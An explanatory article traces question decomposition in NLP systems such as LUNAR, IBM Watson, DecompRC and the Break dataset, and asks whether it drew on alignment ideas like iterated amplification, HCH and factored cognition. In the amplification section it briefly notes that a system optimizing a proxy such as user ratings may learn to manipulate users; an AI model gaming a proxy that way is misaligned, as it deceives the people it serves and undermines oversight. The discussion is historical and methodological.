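# Question decomposition in natural language processing, and whether it came from factored cognition

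## Two research programmes that split questions, and how to tell whether one influenced the other

Question decomposition means replacing one question with several easier ones whose answers help to answer it. For example, "Who was born earlier, George Washington or Abraham Lincoln?" splits into two sub-questions, "When was George Washington born?" and "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", with the sub-answers 1732 and 1809. The last step, recomposition, uses the sub-answers to answer the original question. Since 1732 comes before 1809, the answer is George Washington.

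Two groups of researchers have worked on splitting questions into smaller ones. In natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, researchers have since about 2018 built a series of systems that split hard questions in order to get more of them right, though the idea is older in that field. In AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, Paul Christiano and others proposed splitting questions in order to train systems on tasks that no person can do or check unaided. The two kinds of method can look nearly the same. Whether the NLP researchers took anything from the alignment researchers is a historical question, and the answer may differ from one method to the next.

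### Multi-hop questions and HotpotQA

A single-hop question can be answered from a single passage or fact, while a multi-hop question requires combining facts from two or more passages. The question about Washington and Lincoln has two hops. Several later papers on decomposition methods report scores on the *HotpotQA* dataset (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018). Crowd workers wrote its 112,779 questions and their answers after reading pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs.

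About three quarters of the pairs came from articles connected by a hyperlink. These produce bridge questions, such as "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", where the reader must first identify the singer as Thom Yorke and then look up his birthday. For the remaining quarter, Yang and colleagues drew two entities from one of 42 hand-made lists of similar things and asked for a comparison, as in "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" When these questions are split, the two parts of a comparison can be answered at the same time or in any order, but the second part of a bridge question cannot be written until the first has been answered.

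In the standard version of the task, a system receives the question and ten paragraphs. Two contain the facts it needs, and the other eight are distractors that a search program picked because their wording resembles the question. A harder version provides the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles instead. To make the test difficult, Yang and colleagues ran their own question-answering model on the multi-hop questions and moved the 60% it answered correctly with high confidence into the training data. The development and test questions come from the remainder. The researchers read 100 of these by hand and found that 42 required a bridge entity before the second hop, 27 were comparisons, and six needed only one paragraph.

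Two scores measure how well a predicted answer matches the reference answer. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. F1 measures their word overlap. If P is the share of predicted words that occur in the reference answer, and R is the share of reference words that occur in the prediction, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R). For example, if the reference is "George Washington" and a system answers "Washington", EM is 0. P is 1 and R is 1/2, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. F1 gives partial credit to incomplete answers, but also to some wrong ones, such as "George Bush", which would earn 0.5. The reported scores are averages over all questions, usually on a scale of 0 to 100.

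The model that Yang and colleagues tested reached 45.46 EM and 58.99 F1 when given ten paragraphs, and 25.23 EM and 34.40 F1 when given all of Wikipedia. Crowd workers reached 91.40 F1 on a sample of 1,000 questions. Distractors explain only part of the gap, since the model's F1 on the development questions rose only from 58.28 to 66.98 when it received just the sentences that contain the needed facts. Models passed those first scores long ago, but the dataset is still in use. *KGCaRe* (2026), a question-answering system that builds graphs of facts from text, takes 500 of its test questions from the dataset.

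In a paper published in September 2018, a month before the main paper on amplification, Yang and colleagues remarked that a solver could break bridge questions into consecutive single-hop questions. They made the remark in one sentence of their analysis, cited no one for it, and did not build a system that splits questions.

### Amplification: a training signal for questions nobody can label

Every question in HotpotQA has a reference answer written by a person. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from tasks for which nobody can write one. A learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. In Go this comes from the rules, and in photograph labelling it comes from people. But no person can take in enough material to judge a proposed design for a city's transit system, and waiting ten years to see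 how the buses run is too slow to learn from. The paper calls such tasks "beyond human scale". A system trained to optimize a measurable substitute, such as user ratings, may learn to manipulate the users if it optimizes strongly enough.

Their proposal alternates between two steps. The first is amplification, in which an agent answers harder questions by delegating sub-questions to copies of itself. A human expert, H, receives a question Q and writes a sub-question Q1 that would help answer it. A machine-learning model, X, answers Q1 with A1. H reads A1 and writes the next sub-question. After a fixed number k of these rounds, H writes an answer A to the original question. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for this team of one human and several copies of X. The team is slower than X alone but should give better answers.

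In the second step they use ordinary supervised learning to train X to give the slow team's answers immediately, with those answers as the labels. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) uses the other common name for the whole scheme, in which "distillation" refers to this step. The improved X then becomes the helper in the next round, so the team also improves and can label slightly harder questions.

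At first, X answers at random and its help is worthless. H can still answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. Once X can answer these, H can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's plain-language announcement of the work, states the two assumptions this process depends on: given a piece of a task, a person can identify its smaller parts, and a person can do the very smallest tasks directly. In OpenAI's example, the large task is to defend a network. A person splits it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. One of the smallest tasks might be to say whether a single line in a log file is suspicious.

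Human time is expensive, so Christiano and colleagues add a second model, H′, which learns to imitate what H does. Four processes then run in parallel:

1. H answers sampled questions with the help of X, and the program stores the full transcript (Q, Q1, A1, …, Qk, Ak, A).
2. H′ learns from the transcripts to predict the sub-questions and the final answers that H would write.
3. H′ takes the place of H and answers many more sampled questions with the help of X. The program stores only each question and its answer.
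4. X learns from these pairs of question and answer.

H′ learns only how to split questions and combine answers, so it needs far fewer examples than X would need to learn the task from labels.

In one of the experiments, the question is where item x ends up after k applications of a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to another item. For k = 5, the prescribed split is to find y = σ²(x), then z = σ²(y), and then look up σ(z), which is a primitive question with a known answer. Carrying out every split down to the primitive questions would save no look-ups, because the full tree for k = 63 contains 63 of them, as many as applying the rule 63 times. The saving comes from distillation, since a trained X computes σ²(y) in one pass without splitting it further.

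The other four tasks were of the same kind (shortest paths in a graph, for example), and a hand-written algorithm split the questions instead of a human. Training by amplification succeeded on all five tasks. It was at worst modestly slower than training a model on the true answers, and it used about twice the computation per question. It called the splitting algorithm between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. This is evidence that the loop can be stable when every split is correct by construction. Christiano and colleagues point out that they did not test whether people can split interesting questions about the world, which they left to later work.

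Two of their remarks bear on any comparison with NLP. First, a split does not have to be efficient; it only has to help a little, because X can learn from a team that does even slightly better than it does. Second, the tree of sub-questions is used only during training. After that only X remains, and it may solve the task in an entirely different way from H.

### HCH and factored cognition

The scheme does not specify how often the loop should run. Christiano calls the ideal case HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". If a man named Hugh had a machine that answered any question exactly as he would answer it with the same machine, he could consult a copy of himself, who could consult a further copy, without end. The result is an unlimited tree of people who each think for a short time and pass sub-questions down. HCH cannot be built, but Christiano uses it to specify what a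 person's considered judgment would be. A training process such as amplification attempts to approximate HCH with a model that needs only an ordinary amount of compute.

All of this assumes that hard thinking can be divided into small pieces. The non-profit research organisation Ought studied that assumption under the name factored cognition, first as a research question and later through experiments and software. Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses the term for any arrangement that divides a demanding piece of thinking into many small tasks, most of them independent of one another. In Ought's example, a person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and may hand up to 100 tasks to assistants who are copies of that person. Each assistant also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that the person sees the answer immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of the person. If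 each assistant also has 100 assistants, there are 10,000 people on the second level, and the question is which problems stay out of reach however many levels one adds. The time limit is short so that thinking becomes many small recorded actions, which a machine-learning system can learn to imitate.

Factored cognition is hardest to apply to problems that take a person weeks of study. Someone halfway through a mathematics textbook has built up concepts that are difficult to convey to a stranger in a 15-minute task. Whether thinking can be factored is a separate question from whether amplification works as a training method. Amplification would have little to train on if thinking could not be factored, but even if it could, someone would still need a safe way to train on the results.

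Christiano named HCH on 29 January 2016, having already described variants of the process. On 2 October 2016 he set out the general problem as capability amplification, which he had earlier called bootstrapping. The idea soon reached people outside his circle. Barnes (2018) presented it in *Amplification and dialogue as mechanisms for safe advanced AI* at a seminar in Cambridge's engineering department on 24 January 2018. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought presented factored cognition in Berkeley on 25 April 2018 and at two other venues in May. The paper with the experiments followed in October 2018, and OpenAI's announcement is dated 22 October.

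### What amplification adds to divide-and-conquer

Programmers have always split large problems into small ones, so splitting questions is not by itself evidence that a method drew on alignment research. Four features of amplification are more specific, though some are stronger evidence of influence than others.

The first is unlimited recursion. In HCH, every helper may split its question again, to any depth, and the same kind of agent works at every level. Multi-hop datasets give researchers no reason to build that, because one round of splitting is usually enough. *Locate Then Ask* (2022), a paper on step-by-step question answering, reports that HotpotQA questions take two hops and that those in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar dataset, take two to four.

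Amplification also relies on workers who see only their own sub-question. Ought wants contributions from people "who don't know the big picture", and in the 2018 experiments an independent copy of X answers each sub-question. Such isolation suggests influence from alignment work only where the designers impose it on purpose, and especially where they accept worse answers to keep it. An ordinary NLP system that sends sub-questions to an off-the-shelf single-hop model also isolates that model, but only because the model accepts just a question and a few paragraphs as input.

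Distillation is rarer in question answering. NLP researchers who split questions generally do so while the system is answering, and some consider the visible sub-questions a benefit to the user, whereas amplification discards the sub-questions after training. However, researchers outside alignment also use slow processes to train fast ones. Christiano and colleagues call their method very similar to Expert Iteration and AlphaZero, in which a search procedure finds good moves in a board game and a network learns to predict them.

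Amplification's inventors claim that it is new because it has no reference answer. A game-playing system can use the rules to determine who won, but in amplification the only standard for a good answer is how the human splits questions and combines the answers. OpenAI made the same distinction in its announcement, where it contrasted amplification with learning algorithms that decompose a problem while solving it. *HotpotQA* and similar benchmarks differ from amplification in this respect because they score every prediction against a stored answer. An NLP method that used no stored answers, and trained on the output of its own decompositions to go beyond what people can label, would resemble amplification in the respect that matters most to its inventors.

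### Evidence of influence

An earlier idea can influence a method by giving researchers a reason to pursue it (influence on motive) or by shaping how it works (influence on technique). Either can easily occur without the other. For example, a team might read about amplification, conclude that splitting questions is worth a year's work, and then build the system entirely with tools from machine translation.

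The authors' own statements are the most direct evidence for either kind. A statement in the paper counts for more than one made years later, when a link to a well-known idea may have become flattering. But a later statement can still be true, and authors often use a talk or a thesis to explain motives that they had no room for in a conference paper.

A citation is useful as evidence only when one has checked what it supports in its sentence. In *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020) cite the amplification paper in their introduction to motivate the project, explaining that good performance on simple questions can help with harder ones. When describing how they find candidate sub-questions, they write "Inspired by" and name an earlier paper on question retrieval. The reference list does not show that the first citation concerns the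 motive and the second the technique.

Personal and funding ties show that researchers had the opportunity to learn of an idea, but not that it influenced them, since people can share offices and funders with colleagues whose ideas they never use. Christiano and Owain Evans sat on Ought's board, so the connection between Ought and amplification is clear even without a citation. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for Christiano's work on human oversight from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety research. *HotpotQA* acknowledges Facebook, Google, Nvidia, the Montreal institute Mila and three American government agencies, but no non-profit that funds AI safety research.

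Dates can rule out influence if a method appeared before anyone had stated the idea. The amplification paper of October 2018 is the obvious source to cite for the idea here, but the idea had by then been public for more than two and a half years, so it could in principle have influenced a method from early 2018. Alignment researchers could also have been influenced by the NLP literature on splitting questions, although the amplification paper cites none of it.

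The last test is whether the distinctive features of one programme appear in the other. General resemblance is weak evidence of influence because the problem itself produces it. In October 2016, Christiano illustrated amplification with the question of whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. He split it into how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), then compared the two amounts. HotpotQA's comparison questions, published two years later, have the same form, but Yang and colleagues need not have read Christiano's example, because anyone comparing two things would look up each one first.

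A missing citation is weak evidence against influence. Conference papers have page limits, and authors tend to cite the work that reviewers will expect to see. Before October 2018, there was little about amplification that an NLP researcher would have considered citable. Researchers also pick up ideas in conversation, or from a third paper that they cite instead of the original source.

Some invented numbers show how much each kind of evidence should change a reader's estimate. Suppose the chance that alignment work influenced a given method is 20% before looking, and that half of all influenced authors would fail to cite the source. Finding no citation then lowers the chance to about 11%, which weakens the claim of influence but does not refute it. Suppose instead that the method splits questions, as would all influenced methods and 90% of uninfluenced methods for multi-hop questions. This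 raises the chance from 20% to only about 22%. A distinctive feature, such as training without reference answers, is stronger evidence. If 30% of influenced methods and only 2% of the rest had it, finding it would raise the chance from 20% to almost 80%. Without a statement by the authors, a citation or such a feature, the claim of influence is unsupported, but calling it false would take further evidence.

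## Decomposition before amplification: from database questions to IBM Watson and DecompRC

Computer scientists wrote programs that split questions into parts long before anyone wrote about amplification. The earliest systems did this as a by-product of semantic parsing, which means translating a question from ordinary language into a formal query that a computer can run.

### Semantic parsing: the parts of a query as sub-questions

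LUNAR let geologists ask in English about the chemistry of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) describes its three stages. A parser turned the question into a grammatical tree, a set of rules turned the tree into a query, and a third component ran the query on a table with 13,000 entries. In a 1971 demonstration, LUNAR answered 78% of the questions correctly. It failed on 12% because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in its dictionary, and on 10% because of real problems with parsing or interpretation. The geologists could use any wording, but they had to ask about things in the database, and the test excluded comparatives.

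A query in LUNAR's query language already contains sub-questions. The expression `(CONTAIN S10046 OLIV)` means that rock sample S10046 contains the mineral olivine, and LUNAR could check this and print yes or no. The same expression can also be part of a longer one, such as `(AND (CONTAIN S10046 OLIV) (NOT (CONTAIN S10046 PLAG)))`, which is true if the sample contains olivine but no plagioclase. LUNAR answers two sub-questions, whether the sample contains olivine and whether it contains plagioclase, and then recombines the answers using NOT and AND.

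Woods also lists the question "In which breccias is the average concentration of titanium greater than 6 percent?" (breccias are rocks made of cemented fragments). To answer it, a program must list the breccias, calculate an average for each, and compare each average with 6 percent. Expressions of this kind can nest to any depth, so deep nesting alone is weak evidence of a link to HCH. In LUNAR, the grammar of the original sentence fixed the whole structure in advance, whereas HCH allows a choice about splitting at each level.

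### IBM Watson: parallel and nested clues

LUNAR could answer only questions its database covered. IBM built Watson to compete with human champions at *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz in which the clues are statements on almost any topic and players name the thing described. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) report in *Building Watson* that the system could look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2% of clues. For the rest, it relied largely on searching text such as encyclopedias and news articles.

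Text search works poorly when a clue combines facts that no single document mentions together. The answer to one clue is an "archaic term for a mischievous or annoying child" that can also mean a rogue or scamp. Ferrucci and colleagues did not expect to find both meanings in one sentence of Watson's sources, but if Watson searches for each meaning separately, the answer common to both searches is "rapscallion". Clues in the "Before and After" category also needed an unusual kind of recomposition, because players have to join two answers together, as in "A Hard Day's Night of the Living Dead".

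*Fact-based question decomposition in DeepQA* (Kalyanpur, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account of the method. DeepQA is Watson's software architecture. Kalyanpur and colleagues call a clue parallel if its parts are independent facts about the same answer, as with "rapscallion", and nested if Watson must first identify something else the clue mentions and then put that into the rest of the clue.

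Hand-written rules found the parts of a parallel clue by looking for grammatical units such as relative clauses. One clue describes a man who died in 1801 and whose life story appeared on a DVD titled "Triumph and Treason". It splits into a question about the date and a question about the DVD, but the first is too vague to answer by itself because so many men died in 1801. The researchers therefore copied the names and dates from the rest of the clue into the category label, which Watson took into account but weighted less than the clue. Without this context, splitting clues hardly improved on leaving them whole.

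For every sub-question, Watson produced a ranked list of candidate answers, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The simplest way to combine the lists would be to multiply each candidate's confidences. That assumes the sub-questions are independent, which was no longer true once they shared context, and it gives reliable and unreliable splitting rules the same weight. Kalyanpur and colleagues instead used logistic regression, a standard method that learns how much each piece of evidence should count:

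P(candidate is correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

The inputs x included Watson's confidence in the candidate when it answered the whole clue, whether the candidate ranked first for the whole clue, and the number of sub-questions for which the candidate ranked in the top ten. Each splitting rule also had its own input, which was Watson's confidence in the candidate on the fact that the rule had found. Training on clues with known answers set the weights w, so a rule that often split clues badly would count for less.

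Watson used a simpler formula for nested clues, multiplying its confidence in the two answers in a chain. It kept the final answer only if this product beat its confidence in the answer to the unsplit clue. One clue asks for a television series whose later host was played by Daniel J. Travanti in a 1983 film about a kidnapping. Watson rewrote the clue to ask for the film and got *Adam*. It then put that title into the original clue and got the correct answer, *America's Most Wanted*, with a confidence of 0.96. Watson also tried asking for "this kidnapping", which has no sensible answer, and got "children" with a confidence of 0.1, low enough for Watson to discard it under the formula.

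The test used 1,269 clues from Final Jeopardy!, the hardest round, where qualified human players get about 48% right. Watson got about 51% right without splitting. With both kinds of splitting, it gained 23 correct answers and lost five, a net improvement of 1.4 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant, but small given that the rule for nested clues alone applied to 57% of the test clues. A later journal article from the same team, *Parallel and nested decomposition for factoid questions* (Boguraev, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2013), argues that vocabulary and grammar are enough to recognise where a question should split.

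### From neural modules to a tree of web searches

Later systems replaced many of these hand-written rules with neural networks. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) addressed questions about pictures. "Where is the dog?" and "What color is the dog?" both require finding the dog, so the researchers trained small networks, or modules, for reusable steps and assembled them differently for each question. *Survey of Recent Advances in Visual Question Answering* (2017) describes a "find" module that marks the relevant region of the picture and a "describe" module that predicts an answer from the picture and that region. The sub-answers are therefore maps of the image instead of words.

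The method still relied on a semantic parser to choose how to arrange the modules, and *Visual Question Answering* (2016), another survey, identifies this reliance as the method's bottleneck. In *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016), a trained component chooses the arrangement, and the method also works on databases.

Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, split questions into pieces of text that a search engine could handle. They represent each split as a computation tree. The leaves of the tree are strings of words, and every other node is a function that takes the results of the nodes below it. If a node t has the function f and the children c₁ to cₖ, its value is

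⟦t⟧ = f(⟦c₁⟧, …, ⟦cₖ⟧)

The value of the top node is the answer. The function SIMPQA sends a simple question to the search engine and extracts answers from the results. COMP inserts each answer from one question into another, and CONJ keeps only the answers that two questions share. In their main example, the question is which city hosted the Euro 2012 football tournament and is also the birthplace of the author of *Without End*:

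1. SIMPQA looks up the author and finds two people, Ken Follett and Adam Zagajewski.
2. COMP puts each name into "birthplace of VAR", where VAR marks the gap, and gets Cardiff and Lviv.
3. SIMPQA looks up the host cities and gets Warsaw, Kiev, Lviv and others.
4. CONJ finds the one city that is in both sets, Lviv.

The model Talmor and Berant trained could not have produced this tree, because it allowed only one COMP or CONJ per question. It output a function and two word positions. For "Where is the birthplace of the writer of Standup Shakespeare", the correct output is COMP 5 9. Counting from zero, words 5 to 9 are "the writer of Standup Shakespeare", which becomes the first sub-question, and VAR replaces them in the second. For "What film featured Taylor Swift and was directed by Deborah Aquila", the correct output is CONJ 5 1. The question splits at word 5, and word 1, "film", is copied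 to the start of the second part.

The training examples came from semantic parsing. Talmor and Berant began with 4,737 questions that already had database queries, combined and extended the queries automatically, and had crowd workers rephrase the machine-made questions in natural English. The final dataset, *ComplexWebQuestions*, has 34,689 questions. Talmor and Berant knew where each machine-made question split, so they could estimate the split point in its rephrased version by matching words between the two.

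The system also searched for each question without splitting it, and returned whichever answer scored higher. Its top answer was correct for 27.5% of the test questions, compared with 20.8% when it never split. It would have reached 33.7% if it had always made the better choice between splitting and not splitting. Splitting also helped when a different program extracted the answers, raising the result from 18.6% to 22.0%. People with a search engine and four minutes per question reached 63%.

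### DecompRC: copying sub-questions out of the question

HotpotQA's questions came without database queries that could show how to split them. *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) simplified the task so that it didn't require thousands of hand-written splits. Its system, DecompRC, only marks a few positions in the question, and fixed rules then turn the marked spans into sub-questions. The rules differ for each of three question types.

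For a bridging question, the model marks the start and end of a span and its main noun. In "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?", the span runs from "the player" to "MVP". Replacing "the" with "which" turns the span into the first sub-question. Replacing the span with the placeholder ANS gives the second, "Which team does ANS play for?" A single-hop model answers the first with "Buddy Hield", which then replaces ANS in the second.

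The answer to an intersection question must meet two conditions, such as being an actor who was in both *Stories USA* and *The Office*. The model marks two positions that cut the question into three segments, and the sub-questions share the middle one. For a comparison such as "Who was born earlier, Emma Bull or Virginia Woolf?", it marks the two names. The program then generates a sub-question about each date of birth and applies one of ten fixed operations to the answers, in this case picking the smaller number. Min and colleagues examined 200 questions, of which 184 needed more than one hop. They classed 47% as bridging, 23% as intersection and 22% as comparison, and the remaining 8% fitted none of these types.

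To choose the positions, the system uses BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, which turns each word of the question into a list of numbers. If U is the table of these numbers and W is a matrix learned in training, then

Y = softmax(UW)

gives the probability Yᵢⱼ that word i is the jth position to mark. The program selects the positions, in order, whose probabilities have the highest product. Training took 200 annotated bridging questions and 200 annotated intersection questions. The comparison questions needed no new annotation.

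DecompRC tries every type of decomposition on a question, as well as leaving the question whole, and gets an answer from each. A second BERT model then takes the question, the type, the answer and the supporting paragraph, and scores how likely the answer is to be right. DecompRC returns the answer with the highest score. Unlike amplification, training this scorer requires reference answers, because the type treated as correct for each HotpotQA training question is the one that led to the reference answer.

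Min and colleagues compared DecompRC with a BERT model that read the whole question, and also trained a version of each without multi-hop questions and answers. This table gives each model's F1 on the development questions. For the last column, they replaced the eight distractor paragraphs with new ones.

| System | Ten paragraphs | All of Wikipedia | New distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecompRC | 70.57 | 43.26 | 59.07 |
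| BERT, question unsplit | 67.08 | 38.40 | 44.68 |
| DecompRC, single-hop training | 61.73 | 39.17 | 58.30 |
| BERT, single-hop training | 56.27 | 29.97 | 49.64 |

Splitting helped in every comparison between models with similar training, and it helped most when the distractors changed. The top score also depended on rescoring. When the system had to choose the question type before answering, its F1 was 63.59, lower than that of ordinary BERT on unsplit questions. Rescoring added seven points, and always choosing the best type would have given 76.75. On the official test set, DecompRC scored 69.63 with ten paragraphs, just behind the unpublished system BERT Plus at 69.76.

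Another test reversed 665 comparison questions, for example by changing "earlier" to "later". A system earned credit for a pair only to the extent that it answered both versions correctly. DecompRC scored 55.80 F1 and BERT 19.27, which suggests that BERT often answered without understanding the comparison.

Min and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles Ought's work. People answered the sub-questions of 50 bridging questions without seeing the originals, to find the upper limit for this kind of sub-question. They reached 72.67 F1, and seven of the 15 failures came from the splitting itself. One question asked which animal races as part of a certain college football game, but its first sub-question asked only for the game. The paragraphs mentioned several games, and the sub-question didn't specify the one with the racing animal. The researchers treated this isolation as a defect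 and suggested supplying the original question, whereas factored cognition depends on answering sub-questions in isolation.

DecompRC could not count, and it could not split a question whose second hop was only implied. Researchers later tried to split questions without a hand-written rule for each type, in projects including the QDMR notation, unsupervised decomposition and Text Modular Networks.

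### Did HotpotQA questions need splitting?

Three of DecompRC's four authors also helped to write the main criticism of its test set, HotpotQA. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a single-hop BERT model that reached 67 F1, about as good as the best multi-hop systems. People who did not see all the necessary paragraphs could answer more than 80% of the questions. For example, one question is about when the singer of Radiohead was born. If only one of the ten paragraphs gives a singer's date of birth, a system can return that date without working out who sings in Radiohead.

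This weakens the case for decomposition, but the DecompRC paper partly answers the objection. It separates the 3,426 development questions that its single-hop models could solve from the 3,979 that they could not. Decomposition raised F1 from 82.98 to 84.31 on the solvable questions, and from 53.38 to 58.74 on the others. Most of the benefit therefore came from questions that the single-hop models could not solve.

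In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (2019), Jiang and Bansal changed the test by adding documents designed to fool a model that relies on shortcuts. According to *Ask to Understand* (2022), these documents contain false facts made by replacing the names in the real chain of reasoning. In the Radiohead example, one could be a paragraph with another singer's date of birth. Jiang and Bansal found that a leading model performed significantly worse on the changed test. The model improved after training on such documents, but a model designed to reason in two hops did better both before and after that training.

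*MuSiQue* (2021) built a dataset by joining single-hop questions. For example, "Who is the singer of Radiohead?" and "When was Thom Yorke born?" would become one question asking when the singer of Radiohead was born. Two questions can be joined if the second mentions the answer to the first, and longer chains and branching graphs are possible. *MuSiQue* kept combinations that seemed to require every step. Each question comes with its sub-questions and their answers, so decomposition was now part of how researchers built the test. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) still uses the dataset, evaluating models on 2,417 of its questions, including 405 with four hops.

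### The order of dates

| Date | Question answering | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Demonstration of LUNAR | |
| 2010–2013 | Papers on Watson's decomposition | |
| November 2015 | Neural module networks | |
| January 2016 | Modules with a learned arrangement | Christiano names HCH |
| October 2016 | | Christiano describes capability amplification |
| March 2018 | Talmor and Berant | |
| October 2018 | | The amplification paper |
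| June 2019 | DecompRC | |

LUNAR and Watson came too early to have been influenced by amplification. Neural module networks appeared only two months before Christiano named HCH, and he had already described variants of HCH by then, so the dates alone do not rule out a connection. But the networks relied on a semantic parser, which suggests that they came from NLP.

Talmor and Berant could have known of amplification when they wrote their paper, and so could Min and colleagues, who built DecompRC. But neither paper cites any work on amplification, HCH or factored cognition. Talmor and Berant relate their computation trees to semantic parsing and cite a 2016 paper in which Iyyer and colleagues had already answered complex questions by decomposing them. Min and colleagues write that compositionality in semantic parsing inspired their work, and that the closest earlier system is Talmor and Berant's.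 Neither team used distillation. The claim that alignment research influenced either system is unsupported.

The dates also show that NLP researchers after 2018 did not need amplification to learn how to split a question, but they cannot show why a team chose to work on the problem.

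## QDMR and the Break dataset: decomposition as a representation of meaning

DecompRC could split only three types of question. In *BREAK It Down*, Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020) proposed a notation that covers many more. They called it Question Decomposition Meaning Representation (QDMR) because they treated the list of steps for answering a question as a description of its meaning. They also paid crowd workers to write almost 84,000 of these decompositions, which make up the Break dataset.

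### Thirteen kinds of step

A QDMR of a question is an ordered list of steps, s = ⟨s¹, …, sⁿ⟩. Each step is a short phrase in ordinary English that performs one of 13 operations. A step may refer to the results of earlier steps only, using #1 for the result of step 1, for example. The last step returns the answer.

| Operator | What it does | Example step |
|---|---|---|
| Select | finds the things that a phrase names | Return flights |
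| Filter | keeps those that meet a condition | Return #1 from Toronto |
| Project | finds what stands in some relation to a result | Return the head coach of #1 |
| Aggregate | computes one value from a set | Return the number of #1 |
| Group | computes one value for each member of a set | Return the number of #2 for each #1 |
| Superlative | keeps the members with the highest or lowest value | Return #2 where #3 is highest |
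| Comparative | keeps the members whose value passes a test | Return #1 where #3 is more than 500 |
| Union | puts results together | Return #1, #2 |
| Intersection | finds what two results share | Return parties in both #2 and #3 |
| Discard | removes one result from another | Return #1 besides #2 |
| Sort | puts a result in order | Return #2 sorted by #3 |
| Boolean | returns true or false | Return if #3 is the same as #4 |
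| Arithmetic | adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides | Return the difference of #3 and #4 |

The question "Who are the authors who have more than 500 papers?" takes four steps to answer. The next table gives each step in words and as a formal query, in the notation of *SALA* (2026), a method for prompting language models with worked examples. The results come from an invented database with two authors, Ann and Bob.

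| Step | In words | Refers to | As a query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return authors | | `SELECT['authors']` | Ann, Bob |
| 2 | Return papers of #1 | 1 | `PROJECT['papers', '#1']` | 620 papers by Ann, 80 by Bob |
| 3 | Return the number of #2 for each of #1 | 1, 2 | `GROUP['number', '#2', '#1']` | 620, 80 |
| 4 | Return #1 where #3 is more than 500 | 1, 3 | `COMPARATIVE['#1', '#3', 'more than 500']` | Ann |

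The third column also describes a graph. Each step is a node, with an arrow leading to it from every step it refers to, so this graph has the arrows 1→2, 1→3, 2→3, 1→4 and 3→4. The arrows can never form a loop because a step can only refer to earlier steps.

Wolfson and colleagues define each operator mathematically. For step 3, let Sₑ be the set of authors, Sₒ the set of papers, and V(e) the papers in Sₒ that belong to author e. Then

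group(count, Sₒ, Sₑ) = {count(V(e)) | e ∈ Sₑ}

The result is just the numbers 620 and 80. Step 4 has to know whose numbers they are, so its definition uses a function called map, which follows the references back and pairs each number n with its author:

comparative(Sₑ, Sₙ, >, 500) = {e | ⟨e, n⟩ ∈ map(Sₑ, Sₙ) and n > 500}

Here Sₙ is the set of numbers from step 3. Only the pair ⟨Ann, 620⟩ passes the test.

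The definitions assume an idealised database that contains every entity and relation in the question. A real database might have no column called "papers", so a computer cannot run the query until someone connects its phrases to actual data. The researchers left this step out on purpose, so that one notation would work for databases, pictures and text. To name the political parties of the most densely populated country, a system could even get the country from a database and the parties from an article.

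### Longer steps for reading models

Splitting a question as finely as possible works less well on text. One question asks what year an animated character debuted, identifying the character only as one voiced by the actress who played Pearl Gallagher in a certain sitcom. A full split would start with "Return actresses", then filter by role and by sitcom. A model that reads Wikipedia paragraphs has no good way to carry out that first step, but it may well find a sentence about who played Pearl Gallagher in that sitcom.

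Long phrases in these questions often match long phrases in the text, which Wolfson and colleagues attribute to how crowd workers write the questions. Splitting such a phrase loses the match, and each additional step gives the reading model another chance to make a mistake.

They therefore added a high-level version of QDMR, which merges some neighbouring steps. A select step absorbs the filters that follow it, and "return the birthdate of Jane" counts as one step instead of two. A filter may also contain an implied count and comparison, as in "#1 that both teams scored from". The question about the animated character then takes three steps, to find the actress, the character and the year. About 60% of the high-level decompositions in Break have only one or two steps, while 72% of the standard ones have three to six.

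### How crowd workers wrote Break

The questions came from ten existing datasets: four about databases, two about images and four about text. Break has 83,978 decompositions, of which 60,150 are standard and 23,828 are high-level. Some text questions have one of each, but the 10,575 HotpotQA questions have only high-level ones.

To qualify, a worker had to split at least eight of ten sample questions correctly, and 64 people did. They earned $0.40 per question, or about $12 an hour. Experts reviewed more than 9,000 decompositions during the work and kept only the workers who got at least 90% right.

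Workers could use only the words of the question and their inflected forms, 66 function words such as "if" and "for each", and references to earlier steps. This kept the wording regular enough for a program to recognise the operators from templates. The program converted 99.5% of the decompositions into formal queries, and 93.1% of a sample of 350 queries were entirely correct.

Workers saw the question but not the database, picture or passage it was about, so their steps could not depend on the source. This differs from the isolation in factored cognition because each worker saw the whole question and wrote every step, and nobody answered the steps, so the dataset contains no sub-answers.

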